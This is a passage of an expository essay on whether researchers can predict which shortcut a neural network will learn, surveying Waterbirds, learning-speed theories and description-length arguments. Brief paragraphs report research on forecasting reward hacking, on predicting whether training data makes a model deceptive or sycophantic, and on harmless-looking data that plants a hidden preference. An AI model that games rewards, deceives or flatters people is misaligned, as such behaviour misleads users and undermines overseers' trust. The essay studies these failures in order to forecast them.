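# Can We Predict in Advance Which Shortcut a Neural Network Will Learn?

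## What a shortcut is and what counts as predicting one

A neural network learns a task from examples, without anyone writing down the rule it should follow. Its designers supply inputs with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Usually several different rules would produce the match, and the network may learn one that its designers didn't intend. A shortcut is an unintended rule that works on the examples and on similar data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to cover failures that researchers had been discussing separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. One of its examples is a classifier that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach, because it had learned to detect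 the grass.

Engineers normally discover a shortcut by training the network and then testing it. Whether anyone can predict it before training depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction.

### Two rules for one set of birds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the problem in a simple form. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each picture "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.

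A feature is any property of the input that a network could use to choose its answer. Two features matter in Waterbirds, the bird and the background. The bird is the intended feature, the one the designers want the network to use. During training, the network assigns a probability to each label, and a formula called the loss turns those probabilities into a number that is high when the correct label got a low probability. The training procedure calculates which way to change each of the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many times. The bird and the background influence training only through their effect on the average loss, regardless of which one the designers intended.

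A rule based on the bird labels all 4,795 training pictures correctly, while a rule based on the background alone gets about 95% right and misses roughly 240, including the 56 waterbirds on land. But a large network can memorize those exceptions, and the rule "go by the background, except in these pictures" fits the training set perfectly. That rule and the bird rule are both loss-minimizing solutions, meaning functions that fit the training data about as well as possible. Such networks can memorize exceptions in practice. The ones that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way labelled every training picture correctly, including the rare combinations, but were only 60% accurate on new pictures from the group they did worst on.

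### Why the data do not settle it

Geirhos and colleagues give an even simpler case. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned location. Its architecture gave a reason to expect this, since the paper notes that a convolutional network, a type whose design makes an object's position hard to use, could not have taken this shortcut. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, says there was no reason to expect the network to favour either location or shape because both were valid solutions, but that is truer of the data than of the network.

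According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method together make some solutions easier to learn than others. This combined effect is usually called inductive bias. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations in which a network can learn a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut improves the score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph. Any network that fits such data well enough will use the ink, so the forecast is easy. In the second situation, which they call underspecification, many solutions score equally well on ordinary tests, and networks that differ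 only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data) can learn different shortcuts. A forecaster who does not know the seed can only give odds.

Some formal definitions cover only the first of these situations. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the answer that the intended feature lacks during training, but stops doing so in deployment. The surgeons' ink fits this definition, but the Waterbirds background does not, because the bird already determines the label and the background adds no information. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, to cover both situations. Their sense is the useful one for forecasting because the difficulty lies in ties.

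### Predictivity, availability and the conflict test

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, supply the two terms that most of the later work needs. Predictivity is how often a feature, taken alone, gives the correct training label. In Waterbirds it is 0.95 for the background and 1 for the bird. Some papers use another scale. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), predictivity is the average product of label and feature, both coded as +1 or −1, so the background's 0.95 becomes 0.90 and a useless feature scores 0 instead of 0.5. Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature, regardless of how predictive it is. In their artificial datasets, Hermann and colleagues raised a feature's availability by making it larger and lowered it by applying layers of nonlinear transformation. Networks relied on the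 less predictive of two features when its advantage in availability was big enough, so predictivity alone is not enough to forecast which feature a network will rely on.

Some reliance on a shortcut can be rational, because when two features each carry some information, the best possible classifier would use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much the network relies on the shortcut and subtract how much the best possible classifier would rely on it. They call the difference shortcut bias.

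Availability is a property of a particular feature for a particular network. Simplicity bias is the more general tendency of trained networks to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data. The term means little without a measure of simplicity, and researchers have proposed several. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length, the number of bits needed to write the function down.

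A conflict test shows which feature a trained network uses by giving it inputs on which the features disagree. For Waterbirds, these are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which Sagawa and colleagues made as common in the test set as the ordinary combinations. The same test works for text. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 write-up of experiments run partly with an automated research system from Redwood Research, a language model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

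A conflict test can distinguish only between features that its designer thought to set against each other. Moving the stars and moons around shows whether a network relies on location, but not whether it relies on shape or the number of pixels. Testing that requires varying the sizes as well.

### Three things one might forecast

The easiest task is to predict which of two given features a network will follow in a conflict test, when both fit the training data. The work on Spanish code and English prose is an example. Another is *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, which proposes that two quantities determine which feature an existing language model follows after further training: how easily the feature can be read out of the model beforehand, and how often it occurs with the label in the new data.

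A timing forecast must also predict when one solution overtakes another, or how much data that takes. Waterbirds illustrates why there should be such a point. With 4,795 pictures, the background rule leaves about 240 exceptions to memorize. With a million pictures it would leave 50,000, and learning what a waterbird looks like begins to seem easier than memorizing the exceptions. Marty and colleagues use this intuition to calculate the dataset size at which the switch should occur. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score for its own attempts, the counterpart of a shortcut is reward hacking, or earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks.

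The hardest forecast is the open-ended one, where nobody has listed the candidate shortcuts. The Gradient's article describes rats at the University of Oxford that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. A careful experimenter could have listed hue, brightness and contrast in advance, ranked them correctly, and still failed to predict that the rats would use smell. The machine-learning equivalent is a pneumonia detector described by Geirhos and colleagues. It recognized which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and inferred the diagnosis from how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

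Recent work on language models comes closer to the open-ended problem but does not fully address it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, predict whether a training dataset will make a model deceptive or sycophantic, for example, but each question is about one of 16 listed failure modes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, study harmless-looking text that gives a model a preference, such as a fondness for pandas, that neither human annotators nor leading language models could detect in the text. Their method is to ask about favourite animals and count how often the answer is pandas, so someone must already suspect that preference. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, write that the research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalize, and most of those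 surprises were effects nobody had listed.

### What a forecaster may look at

Deng and colleagues let their forecaster use records of other training runs in the same environment, which usually take less compute, and sample the model's behaviour before training starts. It may not use any update, intermediate checkpoint or result from the run it is forecasting. The same rule suits ordinary supervised training. A forecaster may inspect the data, the architecture, the training settings and the network in its untrained or pretrained state. It may also use pilot runs, which are small training runs made to forecast a larger one. A forecast that draws on the finished network counts as a measurement rather than a prediction.

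*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) is a borderline case of predicting a shortcut in advance. Monin trained small networks on handwritten digits with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the label. A simple statistical model used only training-side quantities from the previous 100 steps, such as the loss and the network's confidence, to predict whether a lasting gap between accuracy with and without the pixel would open within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on held-out runs, where guessing would give 50%. This is a real forecast, since the gap had not yet appeared, and it might save part of a training budget. But it only works once a run is under way, so it can't help someone choose between two datasets before training.

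A less obvious way to look at the answer is to leave part of the forecast adjustable until the result is known. Wang and colleagues add a summary of the training data, multiplied by a coefficient, to an untrained model's internal activity and measure how its answers change. They tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. Training on one dataset raised a model's rate of naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. With four sample texts as input, the method forecasts 17.6% at a coefficient of 2 and zero at a coefficient of 3. Someone using the method on a new dataset would have to choose the coefficient without knowing which one would turn out best.

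### How to score a forecast

Forecasts of which feature will win can be scored by the share of contests they predict correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The feature-strength experiments gave each of 37 text features a single rating, like a chess player's, and predicted the winner of each contest from ratings fitted to the other contests. These predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs when the whole model was trained, and for 96.5% when only a simple classifier on top of the model was trained.

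When one outcome is much more common than the other, 50% accuracy is too low a baseline. Only about 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases show the failure in question, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right 78% of the time. They therefore also test on a resampled set, half yes and half no, where always answering "no" would score 50% and their best method scores 69.7%. Their other measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), for which lower is better. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, but the better baseline is always answering 0.22, the approximate failure rate, which would score about 0.17. Their method scores 0.134.

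When the outcome is a quantity, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the actual one. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Hunter and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model towards one trait would shift its other traits, without seeing the results. The best of these forecasts reached about 0.35. Rank correlation doesn't measure how far predicted values are from the actual ones. A forecaster could rank ten training recipes perfectly by risk but predict every onset at twice its true step, so the forecasts would be no use for deciding when to stop training, even though they could guide the choice of recipe.

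Deng and colleagues report both kinds of score for this reason. Over eight unseen recipes, their simulator has a rank correlation of 0.85 and misses the median onset by 11.3% on average. They also estimate how accurate a forecast could be, which most papers don't. When they used five actual runs of a recipe to predict five more, the prediction missed the median by 23.5%. Training is noisy enough that a small sample of real runs did worse than the simulator, and an error of a few per cent may not be achievable.

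All of these scores mean little unless the test cases differ in relevant ways from those the forecaster has already seen. Consecutive readings in Monin's experiment share 99 of their 100 steps, so he divided training and test data by whole runs; shuffling individual readings would have put near-copies in both. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models as well as some of the datasets, to mimic a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict those of the next one. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on one with 4 billion. Such tests are harder to pass than one that holds out a random tenth of the data, so a good score on them is stronger evidence of predictive ability.

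### Explaining and predicting

A good explanation of one shortcut may not help predict the next. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) describes how many disciplines assume that a statistical model with high explanatory power must also predict well. It is easy to make the same mistake with shortcuts. When a network trained to recognize cows turns out to rely on grass, the obvious explanation is that grass is easier to detect than cows. Had it learned the cow's outline instead, we could have said just as confidently that outlines are easy to detect. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest possible solution, but add that one must first understand what makes a solution easy. Without that understanding, the claim is consistent with any solution a network might learn, so it can't be used to predict which one it will learn.

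Availability carries the same risk. If the only evidence that a feature was available is that the network used it, calling it available just restates the result. Availability can help us predict shortcuts if we measure it beforehand and by other means. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work that did this. In that work, when two features were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that a linear classifier could read out more easily from the untrained network.

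## Theories of learning speed: which feature is learned first

Theories of learning speed can measure a feature's availability before training by calculating, from the data and the architecture, how fast gradient descent will fit that feature. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each parameter in proportion to how steeply the loss falls when that parameter moves, so the network learns a feature quickly when changing that feature's weights reduces the loss steeply.

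### Two features that are always right

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, a shortcut and an intended feature. The shortcut is 2 or −2, the intended feature is 1 or −1, and both always have the same sign as the label, which is 1 or −1. Either feature alone gives every training label correctly, so they are equally predictive, but the shortcut is twice as large. In a photograph, the larger feature might cover more pixels or have stronger contrast.

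The simplest model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁ × shortcut + w₂ × intended feature

Let the loss be half the squared difference between output and label. Both features are multiples of the label, so the output is 2w₁ + w₂ times the label, and the remaining error is r = 1 − 2w₁ − w₂. If the training steps are very small, w₁ grows at rate 2r and w₂ at rate r. Both weights start at zero, so w₁ is always twice w₂. Training stops when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = 2/5 and w₂ = 1/5. The shortcut supplies 2 × 2/5 = 4/5 of the output and the intended feature 1/5.

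A larger input gives its weight a larger gradient, and the larger weight then multiplies the larger input. Each feature's share of the output is therefore proportional to the square of its scale, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1 here. Many other weights fit the data equally well, including w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which would ignore the shortcut, but gradient descent from zero never reaches them. In a conflict test with the shortcut at 2 and the intended feature at −1, the output is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, so the model follows the shortcut.

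If each feature instead passes through two weights in a row, the output becomes u₁v₁ × shortcut + u₂v₂ × intended feature. Theorists call this a two-layer diagonal linear network, because each input has its own chain of weights. It can compute the same functions as the linear model, but it learns them differently. The gradient for u₁ is now 2r × v₁, so a weight grows slowly while its partner is small.

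If all four weights start at 0.01, the two products, β₁ and β₂, both start at 0.0001. β₁ then grows at the rate 4rβ₁ and β₂ at the rate 2rβ₂. The percentage growth rate of β₁ is always twice that of β₂, so by the time β₂ has grown by a factor of g, β₁ has grown by a factor of g². Training stops when 2β₁ + β₂ = 1, or 0.0002g² + 0.0001g = 1, which gives g ≈ 70.5. By then, the intended feature's product, β₂, has reached only 0.007, and the shortcut supplies 99.3% of the output.

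The starting size matters a great deal. With starting products of one millionth the shortcut's share rises to 99.9%, and with starting products of 0.1 it falls back to 80%. The same calculation gives the shares for other pairs of features:

| Features | Shortcut's share, linear model | Shortcut's share, diagonal network (products start at 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut of scale 2, one intended feature of scale 1 | 80% | 99% |
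| Shortcut of scale 1.1, one intended feature of scale 1 | 55% | 71% |
| Shortcut of scale 2, five intended features of scale 1 | 44% | 97% |

The last row, where the shortcut disagrees with all five intended features, matters most for forecasting. The linear model follows the intended features, while the diagonal network follows the shortcut. Both models fit the same data perfectly, so nobody could predict from the data alone which features a model would follow.

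The 99% figure also depends on each feature having its own path through the network. In a fully connected two-layer linear network, where every hidden unit receives both inputs, small starting weights line up with the combined direction (2, 1) and the split returns to 80–20. Real networks presumably lie between these cases, but it is hard to say where.

### The neural tangent kernel

A realistic network has millions of parameters and no labelled paths, so the neural tangent kernel describes its training through pairs of examples. The kernel's value for two inputs is found by listing, for each input, how much the network's output would change if each parameter moved slightly, then multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This value measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. In sufficiently wide networks with a suitable setup,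 the kernel hardly changes during training, so a forecaster can calculate it from the untrained network.

The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For squared error, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn. An eigenfunction is the same kind of pattern defined over all possible inputs.

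In the two-feature example, the features never disagree, so the kernel has only one pattern to learn, the label itself. It can separate the features only if they disagree on some training examples. Suppose the shortcut is wrong in 5% of examples, as the background is in Waterbirds, and the intended feature is always right. The linear model then has two eigenfunctions. The first, with eigenvalue 4.84, is a mixture dominated by the shortcut. The second, with eigenvalue 0.16, is mostly the intended feature with some of the shortcut subtracted. The model learns the first about 31 times as fast as the second.

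*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* generalizes this picture to data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. It proves that in a linear network, directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. It also shows that if the clusters' directions are at right angles, the weight of each direction once training with squared error is complete is πm / (V + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its distance from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and V = 0.1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.20. With no variance both would get a weight of 1, so an imbalance between clusters affects the finished network only if the examples within each cluster differ from one another.

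The researchers then tested a ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. They defined the availability of a labelling as its alignment with the kernel's top eigenvectors. On Waterbirds, the network learned roughly to separate "waterbird on water" from everything else. It recognized 93% of the waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. This shortcut labelling was more available than the true one, but the evidence is weak. With squared error, the gap in availability averaged 0.018 over five runs, with a spread of 0.008. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it averaged 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045. The network's test predictions matched the shortcut labelling about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82%.

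The researchers also identified the shortcut labelling from the finished network's predictions, so this result explains the shortcut but does not forecast it. Two of their other experiments are more relevant to whether availability could be used to forecast. In one, networks learned to tell dogs from cats when colour usually gave the answer. For an untrained ResNet-18, colour was more available in the early and late phases of training, and the network came to depend on it. For a network pretrained on photographs that included dogs and cats, the animal was more available, and the network depended more on the animal. Both results are what we would expect if availability can forecast which feature a network will depend on.

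In the other experiment, availability predicted the wrong feature. The researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The background was consistently less available than the true label, yet the network's predictions ended up closer to the background. The network had first learned to answer "landbird" for every picture, which is right for 78% of the training set, and the true labels are closer to that constant answer than the background is. The measured availability therefore reflected this third shortcut rather than the two features being compared.

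The paper also tests a rival explanation from earlier work, that shortcuts arise mainly because training favours wide margins, or gaps between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Cross-entropy keeps falling as correct outputs grow larger, so training keeps enlarging them, which in linear models leads towards the boundary with the widest margin. A penalty on large outputs removes the incentive to enlarge them. The paper proves that, as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features approach those from training with squared error, which still favour the larger clusters. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the shortcut labelling also remained more available under all three losses. Margins may contribute to shortcut learning, but they can't be the whole cause.

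### Gradient starvation

Learning speed matters more because the slower feature may never catch up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one reason this can happen, which is that frequent features use up the gradient that rarer ones need. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a theory of training with cross-entropy.

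With this loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when p = 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised p to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, so the network has to learn the intended feature from updates fifty times weaker.

Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The linear model above shows the same effect with squared error. With a shortcut of scale s, the intended feature contributes 1/(1 + s²) of the output, which is 20% at scale 2 and 10% at scale 3. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs between two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. But their "features" are the main directions in the network's gradients, which need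 not correspond to anything like a bird or a background. A forecaster would still have to relate those directions to recognizable features.

In one demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other regularizers and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

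The theory also suggests a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, so that examples the shortcut already handles keep some influence on training. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. A network trained on it to recognize hair colour was 40% accurate on its worst group with ordinary training and 83% with the new penalty. On a version of handwritten digits with misleading colours, test accuracy rose from 24% to 68%. The network still learned the colours, and did just as badly as an ordinary network when given only colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes.

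An intervention that works is good evidence for the mechanism behind it, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the result, because the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings for the digit task and tuned four settings on CelebA. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* used a plain output penalty with one fixed strength, and the shortcut persisted on CelebA. The theory correctly identifies something that can be changed, but not how large the change must be.

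### Learning in steps

The diagonal network hardly changes at first and then learns the shortcut suddenly. This is typical of networks that start from very small weights. They begin near a saddle point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. They leave it slowly, learn something, and settle near another saddle. The loss curve looks like a staircase, and the process is called saddle-to-saddle learning.

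In linear networks the theory of these steps is precise. The relation between inputs and outputs breaks down into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result for two layers, in which each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve. A pattern of strength s that starts at size w₀ reaches half its final size after a time of about ln(s/w₀)/(2s). If w₀ is 0.0001, this time is 2.5 for a pattern of strength 2 and 4.6 for one of strength 1.

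Each of these patterns accounts for a different part of the loss, so the network eventually learns all of them and the theory predicts only the order. But with tied features, learning the shortcut first removes the loss that would have driven the network to learn the intended feature, so the network never learns that feature properly.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, found that the network's internal directions line up with the patterns in the data while its loss is still at its starting value. The time this takes does not depend on how small the starting weights are, but the wait for the loss to fall grows logarithmically as those weights shrink. In two-layer linear networks, a very short pilot run could therefore reveal which directions the network will use, even before the loss starts to fall.

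The most complete theory of the steps comes from Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. They treat a two-layer network's hidden units, or neurons, as either dormant or active, and alternate between two calculations:

1. Each dormant neuron adjusts its direction to increase its utility, which is the correlation between its output and the error that remains. The neuron that first accumulates enough utility becomes active.
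2. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss as far as they can. This leaves a new error, which changes the utilities of the neurons that are still dormant.

Repeating the two calculations gives the order of the steps, their timing and the size of each drop in the loss. In the two-feature example, the shortcut's best possible utility is 1 and the intended feature's is 1/2, so the shortcut becomes active first. It then fits the labels completely, leaving no error, so the intended feature's utility falls to zero and that feature never becomes active. The predicted share for the shortcut is 100%, close to the 99.3% that the exact solution gives for small but non-zero starting weights.

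Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, their procedure matches gradient descent with very small steps in the limit of vanishing starting weights. There is no general proof yet, but they also tested the procedure on a harder, nonlinear task. They trained a network to add numbers modulo 20, so that 15 + 8 gives 3, and represented each number by a shifted copy of a signal made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network will learn the strongest wave first and that the three drops in loss will be in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1. It also predicts that halving a wave's strength, other things being equal, makes the minimum waiting time eight times longer. Simulations of the procedure closely tracked the real training run.

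### Forecasts from raw data

In all of these examples, the researchers knew the patterns because they had built them into the data. Photographs do not come with a list of patterns and their strengths. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some learners, a fairly simple summary of the data can replace such a list.

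Kernel regression fits data using a fixed kernel and is equivalent to training certain infinitely wide networks. For images, the covariance of the pixels gives the main directions in which the images vary and the variance along each. The kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in these directions. A polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant for its degree, multiplied by the variance of every direction in it, counting repeats. For example, if two directions have variances of 0.1 and 0.01, and the constants are all set to 1 for simplicity, then the eigenvalues are 0.1 for the first direction, 0.01 for the second, 0.01 for the square of the first, and 0.001 for the product of the two. Functions with larger eigenvalues are learned sooner, so simple functions of high-variance directions are learned first, but a simple function of a low-variance direction can tie with a more complicated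 function of a high-variance one.

The researchers also broke the correct labels down into these polynomials, which let them predict test error at each training set size on several image datasets, including ImageNet, without calculating the kernel between pairs of images. Ordinary fully connected networks, whose internal features change during training, also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

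This is close to what is needed to predict shortcuts. One could break down a suspected shortcut's labelling in the same way and compare how much data it and the intended labelling each require. The main obstacle is that the formula covers only kernels that are unaffected by rotating the whole space of pixel values, so they ignore which pixels are neighbours. That suits fully connected networks but not convolutional ones, and Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons example showed that this difference can decide which shortcut is possible.

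*A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) extends the approach to when features are learned. It reduces a two-layer network to a few numbers, one for the network's sensitivity to each relevant direction and one for the output weight of each polynomial. A differential equation describes how these numbers grow together, much as the paired weights do in the diagonal network. For a target that depends on a single direction, the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that direction's variance, so a feature of twice the scale takes about half as long. The equation also predicts that the product of two comparable directions will take √2 times as many steps to learn as the square of one, and experiments confirmed this.

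Turnbull and colleagues did not derive the equation from the network by rigorous approximation, and they describe its accuracy as a surprise. The equation is less accurate when neurons specialize in different parts of the task, because it treats all neurons alike. It also applies only to targets made of a few known polynomials, and nobody can write a category such as "waterbird" in that form.

Deeper networks raise another problem because each layer learns from features that earlier layers have built. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximation called Neural LoFi that handles one layer at a time. It finds the directions whose values, or squared values, correlate most strongly with the label, passes them through a random nonlinear transformation and repeats the search on the result. It chooses directions that are both predictive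 and simple in terms of the previous layer's features, so something too complicated for the first layer to detect may become simple enough for the third.

The approximation ranks features and also predicts how much data each one needs before it can be learned. With few examples, chance correlations hide weak features, and a feature becomes learnable once its true correlation with the label rises above that noise. When data and training steps were scarce, Neural LoFi separated animals from vehicles in small photographs more accurately than networks trained by gradient descent one layer at a time. Dandi and colleagues derive the approximation for the early part of training and assume that the later layers start with far smaller weights than the earlier ones. It is the most promising of these theories for realistic networks, but good accuracy on animals and vehicles doesn't show that it can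 predict whether a network will learn a bird or its background first.

### Learned first and relied on last

Knowing the order in which features are learned is not enough to predict which one the finished network will use. In the linear model where the shortcut is wrong for 5% of the examples, training with a learning rate of 1 fits 99% of the fast, shortcut-heavy pattern by time 1. The model still follows the shortcut in conflict tests until about time 3, when it has learned enough of the slow correction to follow the intended feature instead. If training continues, it ends up using only the intended feature. Whether the finished network follows the shortcut therefore depends on when training stops.

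Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed this kind of reversal in a real network trained on coloured digits. The network learned colour rapidly at first, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, even though the noise carried no information about the label.

The reversal happens in the linear model because the model can fit the 5% of exceptions only by using the intended feature. A large network can memorize them instead, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did with Waterbirds, and the eigenvalues for the two features don't account for this. Theories based on description length directly compare the number of bits needed to memorize the exceptions with the number needed to learn the intended feature.

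Longer training can make shortcut learning worse. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that, in two-layer networks with small starting weights, the important neurons gather around a few directions early in training. Because these directions depend on the data and not on the number of neurons, they can in principle be worked out before training. For one family of datasets, in which the label depends on a combination of two features and neither is informative alone, the network's reliance on a few directions becomes more extreme late in training. The paper suggests that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions, and its experiments on images support this. There is no general rule for whether more training helps or harms the intended feature.

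### What the optimizer changes

The derivations so far assume gradient descent on the whole dataset with very small steps. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy. Corlouer and colleagues analysed how this noise affects deep linear networks. It slowed the learning of each pattern, but the networks still learned the patterns from strongest to weakest. Their exact results assume that the layers' weights are matched to each other and to the data, but the order was the same in simulations without those assumptions.

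Li and colleagues found that smaller batches, which make training noisier, reduced the bias towards the shortcut in their experiments. They also offer a proof that full-batch training favours the shortcut while small batches favour the intended feature. Their findings are compatible with the previous result, despite appearing to differ, because they concern which feature dominates in the long run rather than which is learned first. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so I would give the experiments more weight.

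Switching to a different optimizer can have a larger effect. Sharpness-aware minimization is designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. At each step it moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies this method on nearly the same example as above, a diagonal network with two features of scale 1 and 2. With one layer, the method ends up favouring the same direction as gradient descent, but with two layers it can favour the smaller feature.

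The reason is clearest in the version that moves every weight by the same distance ρ. The harmful direction for a positive weight is downwards, so the method calculates each weight's growth as if its partner were smaller by ρ. Paired weights that start at the same value grow if that value is above ρ, but if it is below ρ, the method treats each partner as negative and their product shrinks to zero. If ρ is 0.05 and the weights start at 0.04 for the shortcut and 0.06 for the intended feature, the network discards the shortcut despite its larger scale, whereas ordinary gradient descent from the same start would favour it.

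Another version limits the total distance moved across all the weights. If it fits the data, it ends up favouring the larger feature, as gradient descent does. But Moon and colleagues found that it can rely on the smaller feature first and shift later. A forecast for this optimizer must therefore specify the starting weights and the stopping time as well as the features, even in a network with only four weights.

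## Theories of solution cost: which feature is cheapest to encode

Theories of learning speed describe how a network changes at each step of training. A second family of theories compares the possible final solutions and assumes that training ends near the one that gives the shortest description of the data.

### Counting bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that sequence has low complexity. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin flips. The complexity of a function that turns pictures into labels is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it.

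A short program is little use if it fits the data badly, so the minimum description length principle adds the cost of its errors. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the training pictures, but only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits a model and then uses it to transmit the labels. A label to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 4.3 bits for 0.05. Some of this cost may come from noise in the labels that no model can remove. Every model pays that part equally, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves

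total cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples and D is the excess bits per example compared with the best possible predictor.

In Waterbirds, a rule that gives 95% probability to the label matching the background, and is right 95% of the time, needs about 0.29 bits to encode each label. Because the rule has exceptions, encoding the labels of all 4,795 pictures takes about 1,370 bits. If the bird rule makes no errors, it gives the shorter total encoding as long as describing it takes less than 1,370 bits more than describing the background rule. With a million pictures, this limit would be about 286,000 bits.

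Setting the costs of the shortcut and the intended feature equal gives the dataset size at which the cheaper solution changes:

N* = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended)

Suppose the intended feature takes 2,000 bits to describe and the shortcut 500, and they need 0.05 and 0.30 excess bits per example. Then N* = 1,500 / 0.25 = 6,000. If the shortcut were more accurate and needed only 0.10 excess bits per example, N* would rise to 30,000. If both features were always right, the denominator would be zero and the shortcut would give the shorter total encoding at any dataset size, so collecting more of the same data would not help.

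### Why more data can help and later hurt

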